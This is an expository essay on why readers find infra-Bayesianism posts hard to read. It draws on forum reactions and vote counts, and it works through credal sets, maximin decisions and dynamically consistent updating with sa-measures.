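# Why readers find infra-Bayesian papers hard

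## Infra-Bayesianism and the texts that readers find hard

Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of belief and decision. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed it for research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people want them to. They have published it since August 2020, mostly as posts on two connected web forums, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. A hypothesis in infra-Bayesianism is a set of probability distributions, or a generalisation of such a set, rather than the single distribution of ordinary Bayesian theory. The agent values each option by its worst case within the set.

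The posts have a reputation for being hard to read. In *Infra-Exercises, Part 1*, Diffractor, Parker and Garrod (2022) introduced their practice problems by mentioning remarks that the posts seemed interesting but were "quite a formidable body of work to chew through". Diffractor is the pseudonym of Appel, one of the theory's two authors, who was passing on what readers had told him.

### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

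A Bayesian learner starts with a set of hypotheses about its environment and a prior probability for each. As it makes observations, it shifts probability towards the hypotheses that predicted them well. The strongest guarantees rest on realizability, the assumption that the true environment is among the hypotheses and has a prior probability above zero. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) cites as an example Blackwell and Dubins's theorem that the learner's predictions eventually match what happens if realizability holds and the learner sticks to one policy. Without realizability, there is no such guarantee.

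How badly a learner predicts when none of its hypotheses is true depends on the environment, as Gelb shows with coins. Suppose a learner assumes that a coin has some fixed bias and considers every bias equally likely. After h heads in n flips, it gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) on the next flip. If the flips actually alternate between heads and tails, no fixed bias describes them, but the learner's prediction settles near 1/2, which is as good as its hypotheses allow. The learner does worse if the sequence is one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, with each run twice as long as the last. After seven flips it has seen five heads and gives heads a probability of 2/3, just before eight tails in a row. Much the same happens at the end of every later run, and the learner takes longer to recover each time.

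Kosoy argues that no set of hypotheses is big enough to prevent this once the learner is part of the world it is learning about. In a March 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, she argued that an agent has to compute with all of its hypotheses, so each of them must be computationally simpler than the agent. The agent is then too complex to fit into its own hypothesis space, and so is any world that contains it.

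Other agents cause the same problem. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes two players, Alice and Bob, who know the rules of a game but not each other's strategies. Each assumes the other's strategy belongs to some class H. A strategy that learns to do well against everything in H might not be in H itself, so if both players use such strategies, at least one may face a strategy they had ruled out. Finding a natural and general class that avoids this is called the grain of truth problem, which remains open despite partial progress.

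A commenter on Gelb's post pointed out a weakness in the complexity argument, which is that a learner can sometimes identify a hypothesis it can't feasibly compute. Suppose a network of points and links is labelled either with the size of the largest group of points that all link to each other, or with the size of the largest group that has no links between its points. Both sizes are infeasible to compute for large networks in general. But a learner can find out which rule is in use with a single query, because for a network of n points that all link to each other, the first rule gives n and the second gives 1. Another commenter agreed but thought the point mostly immaterial, since outside contrived cases a class that is feasible to learn rarely contains hypotheses that are infeasible to evaluate. It is even less likely that anyone could write down such a class that includes an exact description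 of the universe. This is a judgement of plausibility, not a theorem, but it seems hard to dispute for an agent acting in the physical world.

Learning theory already had a response to non-realizability called agnostic learning, which assumes nothing about the environment and aims only to do nearly as well as the best strategy in a given class. Kosoy and Pathak object that such guarantees are difficult to obtain outside supervised learning (learning from labelled examples). In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by acting and collecting rewards, the agnostic problem usually requires an infeasible amount of data.

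### Credal sets and the worst case

Like Bayesianism, infra-Bayesianism uses a set of hypotheses, but it lets each one be incomplete. Kosoy's example on AXRP is an infinite sequence of bits in which every second bit is zero and the rest may follow no computable pattern. The matching hypothesis is the set of all probability distributions under which every second bit is zero, so it makes no predictions about the other bits. Daniel Filan, the interviewer, asked why a Bayesian could not simply average over that set. Kosoy replied that the average is itself one distribution, so it makes definite predictions about the other bits, using a rule simple enough for the agent to compute. The Bayesian is therefore certain that the world is computationally simple, which is false.

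A set of this kind is called a credal set, which is a closed convex set of probability distributions. Convex means any mixture of two members is also a member, and closed means the set includes its boundary. The idea is much older than the forum posts, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) says such models have "a long pedigree". Kosoy and Pathak trace the term to the philosopher Isaac Levi and the general theory to Peter Walley. With only two possible outcomes, a credal set is an interval of probabilities. A person who holds such an interval, and has no view about which values inside it are more likely, has Knightian uncertainty, meaning uncertainty without a probability attached.

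To act on a credal set, the agent needs a decision rule, and infra-Bayesianism uses maximin. If Ψ is the credal set and f the utility that an option yields in each outcome, the value of the option is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\Psi}[f] = \min_{\mu \in \Psi} \mathbb{E}_{\mu}[f],$$

which is the lowest expected utility that any distribution μ in the set gives it. The agent chooses the option for which this number is highest. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler showed in 1989 that the rule follows from a set of natural-looking axioms about preferences.

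Suppose that the probability of rain is between 0.10 and 0.25. Taking an umbrella gives a utility of 0.8 whatever the weather. Leaving it at home gives 1 if the day stays dry and 0 if it rains, so its expected utility is between 0.75 and 0.90. The maximin agent compares the worst case, 0.75, with 0.8 and takes the umbrella. A Bayesian who puts the probability of rain at 0.15 expects a utility of 0.85 from leaving the umbrella, and leaves it. Compared with leaving the umbrella, the maximin agent's choice loses 0.05 in expected utility if the true probability is 0.15 and gains 0.05 if it is 0.25.

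No single probability of rain explains both of this agent's valuations. The first matches a 0.25 chance of rain, but the agent values a ticket that pays 1 if it rains and 0 otherwise at 0.10, because the worst case is now at the other end of the interval. Diffractor and Vanessa, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), call whatever picks the worst case "Murphy". They add that an agent with no real adversary will do better than its guaranteed minimum.

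The rule's advantage is clearest when something in the world can predict the agent. Gelb's example has two yes-or-no questions, each with a 1/2 chance that the answer is yes. A powerful predictor called Omega puts one of them to a player, who may bet on yes, bet on no, or decline. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. Bob, a Bayesian, thinks he has an even chance on either question, expects to gain 5 cents a round, and bets. But Omega knows the answers and how Bob would bet. Bob would be right on both questions only a quarter of the time. The rest of the time Omega can choose a question he gets wrong, so he loses 47.5 cents a round on average. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, holds a credal set that covers every way Omega might select the question. Every bet has a negative worst case and declining is worth zero, so she declines. Bob could avoid the loss by supposing that his bets influence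 the true answers, but that would give him a strange picture of cause and effect.

An infra-Bayesian learner still has a prior, now over sets of distributions, and one of those sets still has to fit the world. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) call this realizability assumption "much weaker and more realistic", but they do not claim to have removed it. The learner's description of the world can be partial, but it must be true. For example, they describe a household robot that can predict its own movements and the behaviour of objects fairly well, but can only narrow the behaviour of people down to a range of distributions.

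All of this needs only weighted averages and picking the smallest of several numbers, and Kosoy told Filan that convex sets of distributions are enough for the basic intuition. The posts go well beyond this, mainly to achieve dynamic consistency, which means that an agent that updates on an observation should still want to do what it planned beforehand. Credal sets alone do not guarantee this, so the posts introduce infradistributions, which generalise credal sets much as credal sets generalise single distributions.

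### The posts and papers

Diffractor and Vanessa recount that Appel first meant to gather Kosoy's scattered earlier posts into one short post. The details did not work out, Kosoy found a more general theory, and five months later they had the sequence. Kosoy originated almost all of the ideas and theorems, while Appel typed everything up and fleshed out the proof sketches. Kosoy had worked in software engineering for over 15 years, and at the time of the AXRP interview was a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI alignment. Her recent papers list her affiliations as the mathematics faculty of the Technion in Haifa and the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL). Appel is also affiliated with CORAL.

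Several continuations followed the August 2020 posts. Vanessa and Diffractor called the first continuation a "miscellaneous grab-bag of results" and made one of the August posts a mandatory prerequisite. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel then extended the theory to agents whose hypotheses cover both the physical world and the computations that world runs. The dates and estimated reading times below come from LessWrong's *Infra-Bayesianism* page.

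| Date | Text | Kind | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 August 2020 | Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence | Motivation and overview | 14 |
| 27 August 2020 | Basic Inframeasure Theory | Definitions and theorems | 29 |
| 27 August 2020 | Belief Functions And Decision Theory | Definitions and theorems | 39 |
| 27 August 2020 | Five proof posts | Proofs | 153 |
| 16 December 2020 | Less Basic Inframeasure Theory | Further results | 61 |
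| 28 March 2021 | Inframeasures and Domain Theory | Further results | 33 |
| 6 April 2021 | The Many Faces of Infra-Beliefs | Further results | 63 |
| 30 November 2021 | Infra-Bayesian physicalism | New theory built on the old | 42 |
| 30 November 2021 | Two proof posts | Proofs | 46 |

The estimates add up to eight hours, which is surely too little for anyone who means to follow the proofs.

LessWrong is a public discussion site largely about reasoning and AI, and the AI Alignment Forum is its narrower sister site for alignment research. Authors post there without prior refereeing. Readers respond with votes and comments, and sometimes with a review in a later year. The introduction received 62 comments, *Belief Functions And Decision Theory* received 7, and the five proof posts of August 2020 received none. This drop could mean that readers gave up along the way, but it is weak evidence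 of that because a first post also tends to attract general discussion.

From 2024 the theory also appeared in academic papers, which go first to the preprint server arXiv. Kosoy's master's thesis at the Hebrew University, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), appeared there in May 2024, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published a version of it under the same title in July 2025. Appel and Kosoy's paper dates from April 2025 and Kosoy's *Ambiguous Online Learning* (2025) from June 2025; both later appeared in the proceedings of the Conference on Learning Theory. Kosoy and Pathak's paper followed in October 2026. A separate team, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), built a small working agent on the theory in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*.

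### Two kinds of difficulty

A reader may give up on the posts because of intrinsic difficulty, which any correct account of the same results would have, or presentational difficulty, which a different account could remove. Cognitive load theory, which the educational psychologist John Sweller began to develop in the 1980s, similarly distinguishes the intrinsic load of the material from the extraneous load that comes from how it is taught.

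Diffractor and Vanessa have acknowledged, on the same page, that both the material and the writing make the sequence hard. In 2020 they warned that it had "the math textbook issue", meaning that readers would have to learn many new concepts, each building on earlier ones, and could not do it in one sitting. That warning is mostly about the material. A later edit at the top of the post concerns the writing, and advises newcomers to start elsewhere because the sequence uses obsolete notation and "is not optimized for pedagogy". One of the two also wrote, looking back, that he could probably explain many of the follow-up posts better if he started again from scratch.

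Infra-Bayesian texts can be hard both because of their mathematics and because of how they are written. Rewriting them while keeping the results could help show how much of the difficulty that readers report comes from each. The umbrella example is easy to follow, but it contains no update rule or theorem, so it isn't evidence that the infra-Bayesianism sequence could have been easy too.

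## What readers have reported

The clearest public complaint about the infra-Bayesian posts came from Abram Demski (2022), in *[Closed] Job Offering*, which advertised for someone who could explain the theory better. Demski considered it "a very promising framework" for some problems in AI alignment, but thought it was poorly communicated. He had talked to several people who had "bounced off" the posts, meaning they tried to read them and gave up, and he was "tempted to conclude this is a near-universal experience".

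Demski had trouble himself. He worked carefully through the first three posts and went back to his notes more than once, but he still was not "fluent enough to confidently apply the concepts" in his own work. Unlike the readers whose complaints he passed on, he did not give up. He also had relevant background. Vaniver (2022), in *2020 Review Article*, lists a post Demski wrote in the same year as the sequence about Richard Jeffrey's theory of belief change, which allows more kinds of update than strict Bayesianism does.

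The advertisement asked for someone with good judgement about exposition who could fully understand the mathematics, which Demski described as mainly topology, functional analysis, measure theory and convex analysis. The work would probably include writing new explanations from the ground up and helping with a textbook and exercises. A commenter later asked whether the advertisement had led to a hire and to any results, and someone answered yes.

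### Replies to the advertisement

Some of the people who replied had also bounced off. One had a background in mathematics and had, until recently, been excited about rigorous mathematical work on alignment. This reader had "definitely" bounced off and could not tell whether the theory was worth the time without already knowing what it was about. Another commenter thought the podcast interview with Kosoy was the first thing on the subject they had not bounced off.

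A third reader had forgotten that the sequence existed. When they went back to it, they found they had "read" (their quotation marks) the first four posts before giving up. They then tried *The Many Faces of Infra-Beliefs*, hoping for a summary, but it was one of the longest posts. They searched for videos about inframeasure theory and found none. They realised only then that the posts were original research, explained more or less for the first time. They wondered whether the sequence was meant to secure credit for the results.

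After all this, the reader still did not know "what an inframeasure actually is in words". They guessed that it might be a Bayesian model whose possible events are Bayesian agents, a way "to put some bayes in your bayes". The guess describes the kind of average over distributions that infra-Bayesianism avoids, and it does not include a worst case. But the reader put "read" in quotation marks and may only have skimmed, so this is weak evidence about what careful reading achieves.

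Another commenter asked whether beta and gamma distributions are infradistributions. A single beta distribution is one only trivially, as a credal set with one member. The family of all beta distributions isn't one because it isn't convex, since a mixture of two beta distributions is usually not a beta distribution. The commenter understood that a set of distributions was involved but missed that the set must be convex.

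Some of the criticism in the thread came from people who had not tried the difficult parts. One commenter, who spent much of their time on similar problems, had kept the theory on a reading list for a while. They wrote that the sequence seemed to require wading through a lot of "intrinsically not that interesting things" before the good parts, but added that they hadn't read any of the technical parts yet, so they were describing its reputation more than its contents. Their comparison with logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted, is more useful. They also did not understand, or had forgotten, many of that theory's technical details, but they thought a reader could get its main idea from the short version of the paper or from a talk. Others asked for worked examples or for something aimed at lay readers.

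### Readers who understood part of the theory

Rohin Shah wrote the Alignment Newsletter, so he had a lot of practice reading and summarising technical alignment research. He commented under the introduction to the sequence that he had "finally understood this sequence enough to write a summary about it", and credited AXRP's interview with Kosoy, which came out more than six months after the first posts. His summary goes well beyond the basic idea of a worst case over a set, explaining why updating such a set causes trouble and what the theory adds to fix it. But he wrote that he still did not understand the theory that well.

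Shah had described the theory's contribution as a way to make decisions under Knightian uncertainty while keeping many desirable properties. One of the authors replied that decision theory already included Knightian uncertainty, and that the new part was combining it with reinforcement learning theory and applying the result to other questions. Shah later wrote that perhaps he had not really internalised the learning aspect.

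Much the same thing happened under Demski's advertisement. Someone who knew the theory well told the reader of four posts that an infradistribution is mostly a generalisation of a set of distributions, and that it has a good update rule, which the set lacks. The same person could not remember why an agent can't just update every distribution in the set. One of the authors explained that such an update would not be dynamically consistent. The author added that Gilboa and Schmeidler had published an equivalent update rule in 1993, and again named the combination with reinforcement learning theory as the main novelty. The author also doubted that the performance guarantees depended on a good update rule, and thought good learning algorithms mattered more in practice.

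So two readers who could explain much of the theory to others were mistaken about what was new in it. The introduction may have encouraged the mistake. Diffractor and Vanessa start from the lack of results for reinforcement learning without realizability, but then spend much of the post on how an agent should update. A reader who works hard to follow that argument could easily take it for the main result.

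Other readers of the introduction had trouble with where the worst case applies. One commenter imagined an agent choosing between gambling machines in a world where a meteor might come through the ceiling at any moment. If the agent always considers the worst case, the meteor would seem to swamp everything else. One of the authors answered that an infra-Bayesian agent has a prior over hypotheses and takes the worst case only within each one. The value of an option is

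$$\sum_i \zeta(i)\,\psi_i(f),$$

where ζ(i) is the prior probability of hypothesis i, f is the utility that the option yields in each outcome, and ψᵢ(f) is its worst-case expected utility under that hypothesis.

Suppose one machine has an expected utility of 0.6 and the other 0.4. The agent gives probability 0.95 to the hypothesis that the machines work normally, and 0.05 to a hypothesis under which anything could happen, including a fatal meteor. Under the second hypothesis, both machines have a worst-case utility of 0. The first machine is then worth 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57 and the second 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.38, so the agent chooses as if there were no meteor. But if the normal world and the meteor were in a single credal set, both machines would have a worst-case utility of 0 and the agent would have no reason to prefer either.

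The commenter objected that some actions, such as saying goodbye to people, keep their value even if the meteor comes, so a maximin agent would spend a lot of time on goodbyes. The author agreed that this would happen if the agent had Knightian uncertainty about the meteor itself. But if the hypothesis that allows the meteor has only a small prior probability, the agent would say goodbye only if it gave up very little by doing so. Another reader raised nearly the same worry about having a stroke in the next few seconds and got a similar answer. These readers understood maximin but had missed, or not yet absorbed, that some of the agent's uncertainty still has ordinary probabilities. A few lines of explanation were enough to address the point.

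### The annual review and comments elsewhere

In LessWrong's annual review, users vote for older posts they think made a significant intellectual contribution. According to *Voting Results for the 2020 Review* (2022), users nominated 400 posts from 2020, and 121 received at least one written review, the minimum for reaching the final vote. The introduction to the infra-Bayesianism sequence, the theory's founding text, has two reviews. One is by an author of the sequence. The other is by a reader who calls it their favourite work of 2020 on agent foundations, the theory of what rational agents are, and adds "I say this without actually understanding it".

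The reviewer was probably being modest. They accurately described the core idea as replacing probability distributions over everything with simple rules that don't have to assign a probability to everything. They had found this useful for thinking about the brain, which can't assign a probability to every possibility. They also sensibly objected that finding the worst case still requires an agent to evaluate all the possibilities, which no physical agent can do. Presumably they didn't understand the mathematical constructions. They looked forward to "brave souls" who would digest the sequence for everyone else, and Daniel Filan replied that he had interviewed Kosoy partly for that purpose. He meant the interview as context and hoped people would still read the posts.

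The next post, *Basic Inframeasure Theory*, contains the core definitions. Vaniver notes that it also entered the review, but LessWrong lists no written review of it, so it seems to have dropped out before the final vote.

In a short exchange under Kosoy and Appel's post on physicalism, commenters wanted different kinds of help. One had listened to people trying to learn the theory and worried that the authors "keep overshooting in complexity". This commenter wanted an explanation, with almost no mathematics, of why the theory matters. Another replied that they already understood why it matters and just wanted a gentle introduction to the mathematics. A third had felt intimidated by the mathematics but wanted to understand it at some point.

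In 2022 another commenter asked one of the founders of the alignment field for an opinion on infra-Bayesianism. The commenter wrote that interested people ought to be able to evaluate Kosoy's claims for themselves, but very few seemed able to, so the forums had hardly discussed the theory. The people who did discuss it seemed to the commenter to be reasonably impressed. If the commenter is right, the difficulty of the posts made some readers give up and also left the theory with few critics.

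In *Infrabayesianism* (2022), Morgan Rogers passed Demski's job advertisement on to a chat server for category theorists, who study mathematical structures in very general terms. Rogers wrote that AI safety had a few very advanced mathematical frameworks that only a small number of people could currently access. But Rogers was explaining why the job existed, and hoped to get to know the theory "eventually", so this is not an independent report of finding the posts hard.

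### Votes and comments compared with similar work

LessWrong's figures from May 2026 seem at first to support Demski strongly. Nobody has commented on the five proof posts of August 2020, and *Less Basic Inframeasure Theory*, which takes 61 minutes to read, has one comment and 22 points from readers' votes. The introduction to the sequence has 111 points, fewer than Demski's one-minute advertisement (130) and the post announcing a beginners' video series about the theory (140). These totals are unlikely to change much, since between April 2025 and May 2026 the introduction gained one point and no comments, and the proof posts gained neither.

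However, technical posts on the same forum often get few votes, whatever their subject. Two mathematical sequences by Scott Garrabrant from about the same time offer a comparison. *Cartesian Frames* (2020) adds a first-person perspective, with choices and uncertainty, to a set of possible worlds. *Finite Factored Sets* (2021) develops a new way of thinking about time and uses it to infer which events come first. The table shows the infra-Bayesian figures alongside those from LessWrong's *Finite Factored Sets* page (as of July 2026) and its November 2020 archive (as of May 2025). Rows that cover several posts show averages.

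| Posts | Points | Comments | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infra-Bayesianism, introduction | 111 | 62 | 14 |
| Infra-Bayesianism, five theory posts, 2020–21 | 28.8 | 7.4 | 45 |
| Infra-Bayesianism, five proof posts, 2020 | 8 | 0 | 30.6 |
| Finite Factored Sets, main post | 157 | 97 | 24 |
| Finite Factored Sets, six technical posts | 29.5 | 3.5 | 7.2 |
| Cartesian Frames, last three theory posts | 37.7 | 22.3 | 9.7 |

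The theory posts on infra-Bayesianism have almost the same average score as the technical posts on finite factored sets, and twice as many comments, although they are six times as long. The drop from the opening post is also slightly steeper for finite factored sets. Most of the infra-Bayesian comments are on *Basic Inframeasure Theory*, which has 20. Without that post, the theory posts average about 4 comments, which is no lower than the average for finite factored sets.

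The comparison with Cartesian frames is less favourable. The last three theory posts on Cartesian frames received 16, 25 and 26 comments, even though readers had nine earlier posts to get through first. *Less Basic Inframeasure Theory* came out about a month later and received one comment. Length may explain part of this, since the Cartesian frames posts take 7 to 12 minutes each to read. Diffractor and Vanessa also invited readers to a group read-through on a chat server, and the forum's figures would not include questions asked there. But Garrabrant held office hours for Cartesian frames, so discussion outside the forum can't explain the whole difference.

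The lack of comments on the proof posts probably means little, because they work as appendices, which people rarely discuss. All five have 8 points, which suggests that the same few voters upvoted them as a set. Neither of Garrabrant's sequences has separate proof posts to compare them with.

Forum users evidently like accessible explanations of difficult work in general, not just the video series on infra-Bayesianism. *Finite Factored Sets in Pictures*, an explanation by Magdalena Wache, has 189 points, against 157 for Garrabrant's own main post. Users can also vote for an advertisement or a video announcement within a minute or two, without reading any of the theory or watching a video. Points measure approval, and some users' votes count for more than others', so they are not a count of readers.

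Taken together, the figures do not show that infra-Bayesianism fared unusually badly for mathematics on this forum.

### How representative the reports are

Nobody seems to have surveyed people who tried to read the sequence. The direct testimony comes from about half a dozen people who either gave up or felt that they had not properly understood it. Demski and the commenter on the physicalism post also relay reports from people they had talked to, but don't say how many people.

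The way these reports came about probably exaggerates the problem. Demski was recruiting someone to fix it, so he had a reason to stress it, and an advertisement that begins by describing people who gave up invites replies from others who did the same. Readers who followed the posts without trouble had little reason to write in. But people who lost interest after ten minutes would probably never see the advertisement, and their absence makes the problem look smaller than it is.

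Some readers did come to understand the theory. LessWrong lists posts by at least ten people other than Kosoy and Appel that explain, criticise or extend it. Adam Shimi published a 24-minute walk-through in January 2021, less than five months after the first posts. David Matolcsi wrote a long and mostly critical review in 2023, and others have applied the theory to bargaining and to quantum mechanics. Some of them may well have given up at first, or learned the theory from later explanations or from the authors. But giving up cannot be "near-universal" among people who made a serious attempt, unless that includes those who came back later.

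Even so, the reports deserve some weight because of who made them. Demski and Shah were experienced readers of alignment research, and they and the annual reviewer all thought the theory promising. They had good reason to want to understand it, so they were unlikely to call it unreadable just to dismiss it. The simplest explanation for their struggle is that the posts are hard for people like them.

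None of the readers who reported trouble claimed expertise in imprecise probability or functional analysis, and the one who mentioned a background in mathematics did not name a field, so their reports cannot show how hard a specialist would find the posts. Most of the reports also date from 2021 and 2022, so they concern the original sequence and its early continuations, not the later introductions or the academic papers.

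The authors knew little more about readers' difficulties. Appel considered his exercises the most useful way into the theory, but he said feedback on them had been "a bit sparse", because readers had to work through them all before they could tell him much.

Readers' reports are also vague about causes. Readers complained that the posts were too long or too complex, or that they could not tell whether the effort would be worthwhile, and these complaints suggest different explanations. Among those who gave up, only the reader of four posts named a specific idea they could not understand, which was the meaning of "inframeasure", the term on which the rest of the theory builds.

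## The view that the mathematics is hard in itself

Adam Shimi, who wrote the early walk-through of the sequence, thought the posts were hard mainly because of "the sheer complexity of the theory". He thought Kosoy and Appel were both very good at giving intuitions for their ideas. Even though both had answered his questions, he still had to go back and forth between twenty Wikipedia pages to follow the measure theory and functional analysis. The writer of a later explanation similarly told a confused commenter that the general framework was "genuinely very complicated". The warning from Diffractor and Vanessa about "the math textbook issue" also fits this view.

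Shimi's testimony is a little mixed, because he also blamed the difficulty on links to earlier research that the posts leave implicit or mention only briefly. The best argument for intrinsic difficulty is that many readers hope for a simpler theory that does the same job, but the most obvious candidate gives wrong answers.

### The obvious simpler theory

One reader told someone who had written a shorter account of infra-Bayesianism that they had repeatedly tried to follow presentations of the theory and given up. They knew some linear algebra, got lost in topology soon after the definition of an open set, and knew no measure theory. They asked whether all the heavy mathematics was necessary, or whether an agent could just keep a convex set of probability distributions, eliminate any it finds to be impossible, and judge each action by its lowest expected value under the rest. The reader suspected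 that this proposal was wrong but didn't know what it was missing.

It is a good guess. Before the agent has observed anything, it is exactly the maximin rule, and if the set has only one member, it is ordinary Bayesianism. Problems arise with the first observation, as an example from Diffractor and Vanessa shows.

An agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". It has Knightian uncertainty about which of two environments it is in. In COPY, it gets 1 for naming the face the coin shows and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, it gets 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it says. If the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". There are four ways to plan ahead without randomising:

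| Answer if heads | Answer if tails | Expected utility in COPY | Expected utility in REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "tails" | "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| "heads" | "tails" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "heads" | "heads" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "tails" | "heads" | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

The best plan is to say "tails" whatever happens. Suppose the coin lands heads. Both environments gave this a probability of 1/2, so the agent can't rule out either one. Saying "heads" would earn 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, and saying "tails" would earn 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS. Both answers have a worst case of 0, so the agent no longer has any reason to follow its plan. If it says "heads", it will have followed a policy that guaranteed only 0.25 before the coin was flipped, while the original plan guaranteed 0.5.

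A small change to the payoffs turns the tie into a preference for breaking the plan. A commenter on the introduction suggested paying 0.1 instead of 0 for saying "heads" on heads in REVERSE HEADS. Always saying "tails" is still the best plan, with a worst case of 0.5 against 0.3 for matching the coin. But once the agent has seen heads, "heads" has a worst case of 0.1 and "tails" has 0, so an agent that follows the reader's guess will break its plan whenever it sees heads.

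Randomising doesn't help either. The sequence uses deterministic policies to avoid assuming that the agent has a source of random numbers that the environment can't read. If the agent does have one, its best plan in the original example is to say "tails" on tails, and on heads to say "heads" a quarter of the time, which guarantees 0.625. After seeing heads, an agent that follows the guess would say "heads" half of the time instead, and that policy guarantees only 0.5.

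### What the agent has to remember

The guess fails because it ignores what the agent could have gained if the coin had landed tails. An agent that planned to say "tails" on tails expected 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 from that branch in COPY, but only 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. The agent included these amounts when it compared whole plans, which made REVERSE HEADS the more worrying environment, and the right answer on heads there is "tails".

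The repair is to keep two numbers for each environment. One is the probability that the environment gave to the observation, which is 0.5 in both cases here and which the agent does not scale back up to 1. The other is the expected utility that the agent had secured on the branch that didn't happen, 0.5 for COPY and 0.25 for REVERSE HEADS. The score of an answer in each environment is the probability times what the answer earns now, plus the secured utility:

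| Answer on heads | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "heads" | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "tails" | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

The agent had these same numbers when it was planning, so the update can't conflict with the plan, a property called dynamic consistency.

The agent then renormalises the scores. It first subtracts 0.25, the worst-case score of an answer that earns nothing now. It then divides by the gap between that score and the score of an answer that earns 1 for certain, 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. "Heads" becomes 0 and "tails" becomes 0.5. The ranking stays the same, so an agent with only this one hypothesis could skip the step.

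Renormalising matters when the agent has a prior over several hypotheses. For each hypothesis, the agent multiplies the prior weight by the number it divided by when renormalising, which has the same role as the probability of the evidence in Bayes' theorem. This number measures how much the agent still has at stake under that hypothesis. If an observation means that nothing the agent does can matter under some hypothesis, the number is zero and the hypothesis gets no weight.

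Now suppose the agent had planned, badly, to say "heads" on tails. It would then have scored 0 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS on that branch. On heads, saying "heads" brings the totals to 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, so its worst case is 0.25. Saying "tails" brings them to 0 and 0.75, so its worst case is 0, and "heads" is now the best answer. After renormalising, "heads" scores 0.5 and "tails" scores 0, the reverse of what they were.

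Both versions have the same coin, the same two environments and the same observation, and differ only in the agent's plan for the other branch. A rule that uses only the set of distributions and the observation has to give the same answer in both, so it must fail in at least one. This is probably the strongest argument that infra-Bayesianism is hard in itself, because any correct account of a dynamically consistent update has to include the fact that the right response to an observation depends on what the agent would have done if it had observed something else. Bayesian training doesn't prepare anyone for this, because with a single distribution the other branch adds the same amount to every option and cancels out.

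The agent must also keep the probability of the observation. The coin example doesn't show why, because both environments give the observation the same probability. Suppose distribution A gave the observation a probability of 0.5 and distribution B gave it 0.01. If the observation had not come, the agent would have expected to earn 0.6 under either distribution, which adds 0.3 to A's total and 0.594 to B's. The agent chooses between option x, which earns 0.8 under A and 0.2 under B, and option y, which earns 0.4 under A and 0.9 under B.

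| What the agent keeps | x under A and B | y under A and B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each distribution, updated separately | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.4 and 0.9 | y |
| Probability of the observation as well | 0.4 and 0.002 | 0.2 and 0.009 | y |
| Secured utility too | 0.7 and 0.596 | 0.5 and 0.603 | x |

An agent that updates each distribution separately bases its choice on B, although B made the observation fifty times less likely than A did. Scaling the scores by the probabilities makes this worse, because B's scores become tiny and are then always the worst case. The agent chooses x, which was also the better choice before the observation, only when the secured utility is included.

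### From pairs of numbers to infradistributions

These pairs, called a-measures, are the sequence's basic object. An a-measure (m, b) consists of a measure m, which is like a probability distribution except that its total need not be 1, and a number b ≥ 0. If f gives the utility of each outcome on a scale from 0 to 1, the value of the pair is m(f) + b, where m(f) is the sum of the utilities weighted by m. A set of a-measures is enough for both examples above, and the arithmetic is no harder than before.

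Besides updating correctly, infra-Bayesianism is meant to count two hypotheses as the same if no choice of utilities could reveal a difference between them. This second requirement brings in negative numbers.

Suppose only one outcome is possible, with utility f. The a-measure (1, 0) has the value f, and the a-measure (0, 1) has the value 1, whatever f is. Since f is never above 1, adding (0, 1) to a set that already contains (1, 0) doesn't change the worst case, so different sets can be equivalent. The standard version is the largest of these equivalent sets, and constructing it requires a way to add every a-measure that makes no difference. But getting from (1, 0) to (0, 1) requires adding (−1, 1), whose measure is negative.

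An sa-measure, short for signed affine measure, is a pair of this kind. Its measure m may be negative in places, as long as

$$b + m^-(1) \ge 0,$$

where m⁻ is the negative part of m and m⁻(1) is its total, a number that is zero or below. In other words, b must be at least as large as the total amount of negative measure. The condition guarantees that the pair never has a negative value. The worst that can happen is that every outcome with negative measure has utility 1 and every other outcome has utility 0, and b is then just large enough to compensate. The pair (−1, 1) passes, while (−1, 0.5) does not.

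The upper completion of a set consists of every sum of a member of the set and an sa-measure. Replacing a set with its upper completion changes no worst case, because the added sa-measure's value is never negative. If the set is closed and convex, its upper completion provably contains every sa-measure that could be added to the set without changing a worst case. So two closed convex sets that always give the same worst cases have the same upper completion, which can serve as the standard version of both.

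The result is a very large set, but its minimal points alone determine every worst case. A minimal point is a member that isn't the sum of another member and a nonzero sa-measure. In the small example, (1, 0) is minimal and (0, 1) isn't.

An infradistribution is a set of sa-measures that meets seven conditions. It is non-empty, closed, convex and upper-complete, and its minimal points are all a-measures. Its worst-case value must be uniformly continuous in the utilities, so that small changes in utility produce only small changes in value. The set must also be normalised, so that its worst-case value is 0 when every outcome has utility 0, and 1 when every outcome has utility 1. If an agent can't renormalise after an update, it has learned that nothing it does matters. This is like a Bayesian being unable to update on an event with probability zero.

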